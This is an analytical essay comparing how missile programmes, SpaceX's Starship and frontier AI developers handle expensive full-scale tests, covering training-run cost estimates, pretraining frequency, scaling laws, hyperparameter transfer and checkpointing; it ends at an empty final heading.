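Buontempo and colleagues confirmed GAO's finding that the agency carried out 37 per cent of its flight tests as planned. The figure rises to 54 per cent if they count only plans made within two years of the test, when detailed preparation normally begins. About half the changes were deliberate, such as moving a test to match a delivery date, and about a third had causes outside the agency. Money was one of many reasons for the changes. In fiscal 2022, the agency flew six of nine planned tests, and five met their objectives, according to HSToday.

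Because it flies so few tests, the agency relies heavily on simulation. One official told the reviewers that flight tests verify fewer than 5 per cent of the system's requirements. When the agency cancels or delays a flight, it often uses ground tests, simulation or analysis to check the requirements that the flight would have tested. It has no formal way of recording how much confidence it loses by doing so.

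Analysis cannot fully replace flying, because engineers need flight data to find out whether a simulation is accurate. When flights are scarce, the agency depends more on its simulations but has less evidence that they are right. The reviewers found that the agency was putting less emphasis than before on using flight data to validate its simulations.

The agency also wants its tests to convince allies and adversaries that missile defence works, so a public failure does harm beyond the loss of hardware. This encourages "success-oriented" tests, which avoid the more difficult interceptions. Such tests are good for deterrence but may reveal little about the system's limits.

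Buontempo and colleagues note that some companies test aggressively early on to expose flaws. They doubt that the agency could do this with systems it already relies on for deterrence, but think it might with new ones. Meanwhile, the agency has been including more in each flight test. For one group of planned tests, the average number of participating systems and test resources rose from 16 to nearly 26 over successive plans. As with all-up testing, the agency can learn more from each flight, but more things can delay it.

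A shortage of time can also reduce the number of test flights. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the managers of an Air Force hypersonic cruise missile programme cut its planned test flights from seven to five. They told GAO that they still had "effectively zero margin" in the schedule. A serious failure would probably prevent them from finishing the five flights in time.

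### Starship

SpaceX has taken nearly the opposite approach with Starship. It intends to recover and refly both the rocket's booster, Super Heavy, and its upper stage, usually called the ship. The trade publication Payload estimated in early 2024 that a complete rocket cost about $90 million to build. The first Saturn V cost about $1.3 billion in today's money, or 14 times as much.

The company began with prototypes of the ship, which were even cheaper. Between December 2020 and March 2021 it flew four of them to an altitude of about 10 kilometres, and all four exploded in flight or soon after landing. The fifth landed intact in May 2021.

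The complete rocket first flew in April 2023, and SpaceX had flown it 15 times by mid-November 2026, about once every three months. Each flight needed a new ship because SpaceX had not yet recovered one. The company built ships faster than it flew them, and scrapped several without launching them because their design was outdated.

#### What the losses taught

Starship's first flight was all-up in the sense that both stages were live, but SpaceX had prepared much less than NASA had for Saturn V. A water-cooled steel plate to protect the launch pad was still in progress, and SpaceX flew without it because an earlier engine firing had led the company to believe the concrete would survive one launch. The exhaust dug a crater under the pad and threw debris over a wide area. Several engines failed, the rocket tumbled, and its self-destruct system took too long to break it up. SpaceX then installed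 the plate and strengthened the self-destruct system.

SpaceX lost the ship before its planned splashdown on six of the first 11 Starship flights. Some of these losses revealed problems that ground tests had missed. In January 2025, a ship caught fire after vibrations several times stronger than in testing caused propellant leaks. The next ship failed in March at almost the same point in the ascent, but SpaceX traced that loss to an engine fault instead. A third ship lost control in May after another leak. In June, a ship exploded on the ground while crews were preparing it for an engine test, and the explosion badly damaged the test site.

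Starship's tenth and eleventh flights, in August and October 2025, reached their planned splashdowns. It first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026, but an engine shut down early and SpaceX cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). On the fifteenth, the ship flew for about 22 hours, released 26 satellites and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that this was the first such catch of a ship. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico. The company said low fuel had ended the booster's return burn early, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026).

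#### The case for and against

The best argument for SpaceX's method is that it lost fairly little when a ship failed. The ships carried no crew, and the early ones were going to end up in the sea even if everything worked, so in a failure SpaceX mostly lost the data from the rest of the flight. SpaceX also wanted to learn how to bring a ship back through the atmosphere and catch it, which would have been very difficult to test on the ground.

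The Saturn V reached orbit on its first flight, while Starship took 14 flights and nearly three and a half years. The comparison is a bit unfair to Starship, because SpaceX deliberately kept many of the earlier flights just short of orbit, and NASA never tried to recover a Saturn V. Critics of SpaceX's approach have better evidence in the 2025 flights, when three ships of a redesigned version were lost in a row. It seems plausible that more ground testing would have saved at least one of them. But ground tests can be expensive too, as the ground explosion in June showed.

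Some of the burden of SpaceX's test flights also falls on other people. After the first flight, dust fell on Port Isabel, a town several miles away, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, required 63 corrective actions. Its staff also had to oversee investigations of later failures. When the ship broke up in January 2025, debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert or wait. The loss of another ship in March disrupted about 240 flights.

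If each disrupted flight cost an airline and its passengers $10,000 (an illustrative figure), the March total would be $2.4 million. That is small next to a $90 million rocket, so charging SpaceX for it would hardly change the company's decisions. The danger of debris hitting an airliner is a much more serious objection. Such an accident is very unlikely on any one flight, but it could kill hundreds of people who had no say in the test.

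### Why price alone does not predict the method

Developers do not always tolerate losses when test vehicles are a small part of their spending. The ballistic missile programme and Starship both did. Test missiles made up around 4 per cent of the missile programme's commitments. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expected to spend about $2 billion on Starship in 2023, and the two rockets that flew that year would account for roughly 9 per cent of that. The Missile Defense Agency is much more cautious, although its test-related spending was also only about a tenth of its budget.

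Production rate explains some of the difference. A company with another ship nearly finished can fly again within months. NASA built only 15 Saturn Vs, so losing one could have meant giving up a trip to the Moon. But trial and error doesn't require a high flight rate, since SpaceX has averaged about four flights a year, less than half the Missile Defense Agency's rate.

The other consequences of a failure seem to matter more than the price of the vehicle. SpaceX could lose a ship and still treat the flight as useful. A failure at NASA would have put its deadline at risk and, once crews were on board, their lives. A failed Missile Defense Agency test would have shown an adversary that the interceptor could miss. Both agencies would have had good reason to prepare carefully even if their rockets had been cheap.

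## What does a frontier training run cost, and how often is one made?

AI developers are in the missile builders' position only if full-scale training runs are expensive and developers can make just a few of them. Both conditions are hard to check. Companies rarely publish what a run costs, and outside estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of 20, depending on what they include.

### What a cost estimate includes

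*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost $40 million. The second figure is lower because the hardware can be used again after the run. It includes only electricity and the value that the hardware lost during the run, which is called the amortised cost.

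Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips appear. At that rate, new chips lose about 8 per cent of their value in a three-month run. The chips are therefore more like a launch stand than a missile, since a run occupies them for a while but leaves them with most of their value.

A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip time by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Its estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think the method overstates the cost, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals.

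Neither method includes salaries or the experiments before the final run. For GPT-4 and three other models, the researchers also estimated the cost of the whole development. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of that cost, research staff (including their company shares) 29 to 49 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. The researchers assumed, based on what a few developers had disclosed, that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone.

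"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates that the amortised cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Extending this trend from GPT-4 for nearly four years gives a cost of about $1 billion for a run at the start of 2027. Growth rates of 2.0-fold and 2.9-fold, the ends of the paper's 90 per cent confidence interval, give about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

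Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expected costs to rise sooner. Cottier and colleagues quote his prediction that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

### The final run's share of research spending

Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all the models it released, including the unusually large GPT-4.5. OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on research compute, the computing time used to develop models rather than serve customers.

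In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether other companies had the same pattern. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
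| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu had to estimate what the two Chinese companies spent on final runs. They started from the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that each released model took to train. They then used the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

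where peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves. They did not know the utilisation or the price, so they drew both at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges. Most of the draws for pretraining fell between 15 and 35 per cent utilisation and between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. To allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it, they compared each company's spending with models released one quarter later.

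The MiniMax figure is the least certain. About 40 per cent of the company's spending on final runs went to one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still includes the research that went into them.

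The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Even so, a share of 10 per cent means OpenAI spent ten times as much on research compute as on final runs, well above the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues had assumed. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a company's research compute also covers unreleased models and basic research that belongs to no particular model. If OpenAI had abandoned a full-scale run in 2024, the cost would be somewhere in the other 90 per cent. The study therefore can't show how much developers lose on failed runs, only that successful ones account for a small part of the budget.

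### What 10²⁶ operations would cost

In December 2026 Anthropic and its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed a rare figure for training compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the company said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less" and says Anthropic has clarified that the count includes post-training.

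Epoch's formula can convert this into dollars. Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 80 million chip-hours, which cost $160 million at $2 an hour. These inputs are illustrative. Anthropic may use different chips and pay different prices, and the estimate is sensitive to both.

| Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Million chip-hours | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
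|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | 80 | $120 million |
| 35% | $2.00 | 80 | $160 million |
| 25% | $2.00 | 112 | $225 million |
| 15% | $3.00 | 187 | $560 million |
| 10% | $2.00 | 281 | $560 million |

The last row is relevant to post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer rewards the good ones. Producing the attempts uses chips inefficiently, and Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of at most 20 per cent. If half of a model's 10²⁶ operations went on reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation and the rest on pretraining at 35 per cent, training would cost about $360 million. Many models probably cost less, because Anthropic's figure is an upper limit for most of them.

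"Most" also allows for exceptions, which may well be the largest models. In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's most capable line, Claude Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. He guesses 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger run that, he writes, Anthropic has delayed to January 2027. On the illustrative inputs, these runs would cost about $480 million and $2.4 billion.

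Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as amortised costs, so the larger run might have an amortised cost of around $1.2 billion. If Nesov's guess is anywhere near right, the 2024 forecast will have been roughly correct for the largest run and much too high for the typical released model.

Anthropic's figure may not apply to other companies either. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he has no access to their data, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

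### Releases and pretraining runs

Companies release new models every few months, but many of these models reuse an earlier model's pretraining and differ from it only in post-training. Companies therefore do full-scale pretraining runs less often than they release models.

Pretraining loss helps to tell the two apart. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and developers measure it before most post-training begins. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Anthropic's chief scientist replied with his company's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both were discussing possible limits on AI development, but their figures also give some idea of how many runs the companies made.

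Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic pretrained one model and then improved it twice.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have similar losses, about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but their capability scores rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. In this case, repeated post-training improved OpenAI's models more than the larger pretraining run for GPT-4.5 did.

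In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain count 13 models in OpenAI's series since GPT-3.5 (2022), or about three a year. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share one pretraining run, the 13 models came from at most 11 runs.

The series may not be complete. OpenAI may have left out smaller models, and a run it abandoned halfway might never have produced a model worth measuring. The number of runs could be higher or lower than the number of models.

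Similar losses don't prove that two models share a pretraining run, either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into pieces for the model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A new tokenizer normally requires new pretraining, so OpenAI probably made at least one new run in that period that barely improved the loss, perhaps because it wanted a cheaper model. The change of tokenizer may also have distorted the comparison.

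OpenAI's largest runs seem to have been rarer still. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, until a model internally named Spud in about March 2026. gw estimates that the next big step, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed five or six months later. Outside estimates are that such a run lasts three to four months, and gw suggests that some runs may have overlapped.

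Anthropic's pace in 2026 is just as hard to determine. Its loss chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Three new full-scale runs in four months would be remarkable, but developers can also resume pretraining an existing model. Nesov thinks both companies do this, which would make it hard to say where one run ends and the next begins.

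A leading company probably does one to three full-scale pretraining runs a year, with more in 2026 than before. This is a low rate compared with most rocket programmes.

| Programme | Full-scale tests a year |
|---|---|
| Atlas launches from Cape Canaveral, 1959 | 20 |
| Thor launches, January 1957 to June 1958 | about 11 |
| Missile Defense Agency flight tests, 2010 to 2019 | about 9 |
| Starship flights, April 2023 to November 2026 | about 4 |
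| Pretraining runs at a leading AI company | perhaps 1 to 3 |

### A run against a company's budget

A $160 million run costs about as much as 90 Atlases at their 1960s price, without adjusting for inflation, but it is a modest expense for a leading AI company in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That is about $109 million a day, so the run would cost as much as a day and a half of the company's computing. A $560 million run, at the expensive end of the range, would cost about five days' worth.

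Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company took in $17 billion that quarter, or $185 million a day, and made a net loss of $23.3 billion. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but if You's figure is right, revenue more than covered those costs, and most of the loss must have come from something else.

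OpenAI has a comparable budget. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its revenue in August at a little over $40 billion a year. OpenAI depends on investors to cover the difference, but the final run of a single model is a small part of what they are paying for.

The share was larger a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates, partly from press reports of the company's own projections, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion. If final training runs took a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spent about $410 million on them, or 9 per cent of its revenue.

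Smaller companies could not afford a run on this scale. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a whole year, less than the cost of one $160 million run, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $53 million. Denain and Wu estimate that it spent about $32 million on the final runs of all its models. Cost comes much closer to ruling out trial and error for a company like this, which can't afford to train a frontier-sized model, find that it has failed and train another.

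### Time, chips and small experiments

The leading companies make few full-scale pretraining runs, but the price of a run does not seem to limit how many they make.

Lost time probably matters more than the price of the run. A run that takes three or four months and then disappoints leaves a company that much further behind its competitors. If the delay cost Anthropic 1 per cent of one quarter's revenue, it would lose $170 million, slightly more than the illustrative price of the run. Similarly, a short pause in the Air Force's Atlas programme could cost more than a missile.

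Chips are scarce too, although a single run needs only a fraction of a company's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 has the same peak speed as an H800, so at 35 per cent utilisation the whole fleet could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days, and 100,000 chips could do it in 33 days. But a company can't stop serving its customers, and any chip used for a final run is unavailable for experiments.

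Final runs may take fairly little away from those experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes that progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Suppose a company uses 10 per cent of its research compute for final runs. Under this formula, moving all of that compute to experiments would increase the compute for experiments by 11 per cent and progress by about 5 per cent. The exponents are only one researcher's assumption, but similar values would also give a small effect.

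The formula also treats research as a long series of ideas that people think up and test on a computer. Most of those tests are far smaller than a final run, and developers get another chance to correct a model in post-training. AI researchers can therefore try many changes between full-scale runs, and judging by the spending figures, most of the money goes to this work.

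## How do AI developers avoid learning from failed large runs?

AI developers learn mostly from models much smaller than the ones they release. They use small runs to choose the settings for a large run and to predict its result. During the large run, they save their work so often that they usually lose only minutes of it when a chip breaks.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. One common form is

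L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The exponent b is negative, so the other term shrinks as compute grows.

In an invented example, the true relationship is

L(C) = 1.5 + 1.5 × (C / 10²¹)⁻⁰·¹

A developer who does not know this trains three models, with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.69 and 2.45. The second fall in loss is about 0.79 times the first. Under a law of this form, each further tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 0.79 times as much as the previous one, so the developer can calculate the rest of the table without training a larger model.

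| Operations | Loss | Fall from the row above | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | – | Measured |
| 10²² | 2.69 | 0.309 | Measured |
| 10²³ | 2.45 | 0.245 | Measured |
| 10²⁴ | 2.25 | 0.195 | Predicted |
| 10²⁵ | 2.10 | 0.155 | Predicted |
| 10²⁶ | 1.97 | 0.123 | Predicted |

The three small runs together use about 0.11 per cent as much compute as the 10²⁶ run. If the large run costs $160 million, the small runs cost about $180,000 in total.

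Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If noise raised the third loss by 0.01, the same method would predict 2.04 for the large run, an error about six times as large as the noise. This is a good reason to fit the curve to many runs instead of three.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports an early success with this method. OpenAI fitted a law of the same form to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, and without looking at its partial results, OpenAI's researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI worked this way mainly because, for very large runs, "it is not feasible to do extensive model-specific tuning".

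OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. This evidence comes from a single large run, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

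Meta gave more detail about Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations each. At each compute budget, Meta's researchers looked for the model size with the lowest loss. They then extended the trend to their planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and estimated that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

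The formula behind this is so sensitive to its exponent that even rounding matters. The published value of 0.53 gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, and 0.54 gives about 19 trillion. But Meta also found that at large compute budgets the loss barely changes near the best model size, so a moderately wrong choice would have raised the loss only slightly.

Meta forecast a large model's benchmark score in two steps. It first predicted how much probability the model would assign to the correct answers, then converted this into a score using the small models and the older Llama 2 models. On a set of science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

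### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Before a run, developers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. If the rate is too high, training can diverge, meaning the loss rises instead of falling.

The best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) reports that making a simple network 32 times wider changed its best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten. Each unit in a wider network adds up more inputs, and training tends to adjust those inputs in ways that reinforce one another. The same learning rate therefore changes the output of a wide network more than that of a narrow one.

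Yang and colleagues derived a way to correct for this. They scale each layer's starting values and learning rate with its width, so that every layer changes at a similar speed in a network of any width. With Adam, a common training method, doubling the width means halving the learning rate of the middle layers. A developer can then search for good settings on a narrow model and copy them to a wide one.

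They tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They made a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, by reducing the width from 4,096 to 256. They tried random combinations of settings on the small model and trained the large one with the best combination. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as a published model twice its size.

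The comparison has two weaknesses. The rerun used a different attention mechanism by mistake, and the new model used more precise arithmetic because numerical problems kept making it diverge. Those problems also show that a search on a small model doesn't reveal every problem a large run will have. But in the translation and text-model experiments, training diverged every time the researchers copied settings without the correction.

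Later researchers have extended the method. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) covers deeper networks, longer runs and changes in how much data the model processes at each step. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes a video model, reports that learning rates chosen at 30 million parameters needed little adjustment at 1 billion, and that rates from runs of 1,000 steps could be used in runs of 100,000 with a simple correction.

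This research explicitly aims to reduce costs. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), searching for settings directly on large models is often prohibitively expensive. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) offers a rule for deeper networks that would reduce "expensive trial-and-error tuning".

### Spotting a bad run early

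Developers can also compare a large run with smaller ones while it is under way. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that when models of different sizes are trained with the best settings for their data, their loss curves match after a simple rescaling. If a large run departs from the shared curve, something is probably wrong. The researchers used these departures to find numerical faults in large runs and fix them earlier.

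Predicting failure from the beginning of an arbitrary run is harder. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasters the first 20 per cent of each of 682 real training runs, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. It scored each forecast by comparing its error with that of the simplest guess, that the curve would stay at its last value. A score of 0 means the forecast was no better than that guess, and 1 means it was perfect.

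On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, meaning its error was about a third as large as that of the simple guess, and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

Even so, forecasts helped choose between runs. In groups of pretraining runs that differed only in their settings, continuing the run with the best forecast gave a final loss close to the best in the group and used at least a third less training compute than continuing the runs that were leading at the time.

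### Checkpoints and restarts

A large run uses thousands of chips that have to work in step, so one broken chip can stop them all. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining, which ran on up to 16,384 chips. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. It attributed about 78 per cent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 148 caused by faulty chips.

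Llama 3's training run could not have finished without a way to resume after interruptions. At that failure rate, the chance of a single day without an unexpected interruption would be about one in 2,300, if failures occur at random.

Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training. After a failure they replace the faulty hardware, load the latest checkpoint and continue. They lose only the work done since that checkpoint and the time needed to restart. Meta automated most of this recovery and needed major manual work only three times in the 54 days.

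Useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time, so interruptions lasted less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes each on average. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used in the earlier estimates, the average interruption cost at most about $9,000 in chip time. By comparison, an Atlas missile cost about $1.8 million, and a failed part could destroy it.

Developers can save a run's progress to a file stored away from the chips, so they can restore it after a chip breaks. A missile's parts all travel together and cannot return to an earlier, undamaged state.

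Developers had to learn how to limit the losses from failures, partly by trial and error. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a case in which failures wasted 56 per cent of the total time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that engineers restarted early runs by hand and lost a lot of progress, so they saved more often when training a later model. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the training of a model with 65 billion parameters, during which hardware problems occurred almost every week. The team kept four spare machines ready alongside the 60 in use and saved 360 checkpoints.

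Some faults damage a run without stopping it. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance kept 9,600 chips doing useful training 97 per cent of the time over three months, despite 38,236 failures that produced an error. Its system also detected 5,948 failures that produced no error, by watching for signs such as a sudden jump in the loss. By the time these signs appear, the fault has already affected training, so developers may need to return to a checkpoint from before the fault began.

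Checkpoints help less when the training data or the model's structure was poor from the start, because every checkpoint contains the mistake. Unlike missile engineers, who could not change a design in flight, AI developers can still correct some problems partway through a run. Meta, for example, changed Llama 3's data mix during pretraining and used less of the material it had come to consider low-quality.

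### Where small runs mislead

#### Methods whose benefit changes with scale

Developers who use a scaling law to predict a large run assume that it will behave like the small ones. This assumption can be wrong when they compare training methods, because some methods help more at large scale and others help less.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures a method's benefit by how much compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. The researchers compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. By extending the trend to the largest runs of 2017, they estimated a gain of about 77.

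Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same benefit at every scale. When they combined the improvements, the total gain was a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Missile engineers had a similar difficulty with subsystems that worked well alone but affected one another in flight. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, of up to about 29 million parameters, so their figures for larger runs are extrapolations too.

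Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method with a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who tests it only at the smaller scale might reasonably decide not to pursue it.

Davidson mainly asks whether AI could improve AI software at an accelerating rate without more computing power. If much of the benefit of new methods comes from later increases in compute, past progress is a poor guide to progress with compute held fixed. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress by asking how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's model.

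In Davidson's example, a company uses 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model. The measured gain from the newer methods is about 3.3, but at the 2025 scale it is only 2.5. Davidson concludes that this bias from scale is probably small, because compute grows only a few times between measurements. But the final run may use 1,000 times as much compute as the experiment that first tested a method, so scale could matter much more when developers choose methods for that run.

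Some methods help large models less than small ones. Meta found that adding practice material from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of pretraining raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24 and 6.4 per cent. The same step barely changed the scores of the 405-billion-parameter model.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) suspect that better data in general may follow a similar pattern. In their tests of up to 10¹⁹ operations, data improvements between 2019 and 2025 gave a gain of 12, compared with 3.7 for model improvements. They warn that small models benefit more from carefully chosen data because they have little capacity. They also think the main value of many model improvements was to make large runs possible by preventing problems such as unstable training or memory shortages. The benefit of solving those problems can't be measured in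 a small run where they never occur.

#### Skills that loss predicts poorly

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but a skill may improve unevenly. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent raises its chance of completing the task from 3 to 11 to 35 per cent. When small models almost always fail, developers learn little about when a larger one will start to succeed.

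Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model benchmark scores as an S-shaped curve and note that forecasts are especially difficult before the steep part begins. Similarly, OpenAI left HumanEval's hardest problems out of its forecasts because it could not reliably estimate very low success rates. On another test, scores fell as model size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) treats this unpredictability as partly a problem of test design and calls for evaluations with more predictable results.

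#### Reinforcement learning

Kaplan points out that developers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not after reinforcement learning.

The limitation mattered less in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Reinforcement learning mattered far more by the time of o3.

Reinforcement learning is also harder to forecast from its own early results, because rewards are noisy. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the best language model scored 0.43 on reward curves, while the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of the language models' advantage came from reading descriptions and code. Researchers have begun to fit scaling curves for reinforcement learning too.

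### Large runs that disappointed

An exploding Atlas missile was hard to hide, but a company can abandon a training run without anyone outside noticing. There is therefore little public evidence about failed large runs, so it is hard to know how well small runs predict the results of large ones.

GPT-4.5 is the clearest candidate for a failed large run, because OpenAI gained less from it than from repeatedly post-training its other models. But its pretraining may have gone exactly as OpenAI predicted. OpenAI could not have predicted from a scaling law for loss how much more it would gain from reinforcement learning.

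OpenAI's published losses suggest that its difficulty with pretraining lasted for years. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. This fits gw's claim that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, although gw was commenting on a forum, not reporting from inside the company. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models, so the company may also have chosen to focus on those.

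There is better evidence of a mistake in a scaling law itself. An influential 2020 law implied that developers should make models larger without increasing training data in proportion. Later researchers found that it was wrong, partly because it was based on small models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" law implied that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 compute levels, following the older law would have required about 3.7 times as much compute for the same result. They don't know how many developers followed it.

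Such a run would still have produced a working model. Its developers could have considered the run a success until someone else trained a better model with the same compute. This kind of mistake can therefore go unnoticed for longer than a fault that destroys a missile on its launch stand.

### Analysis or cheaper trial and error?

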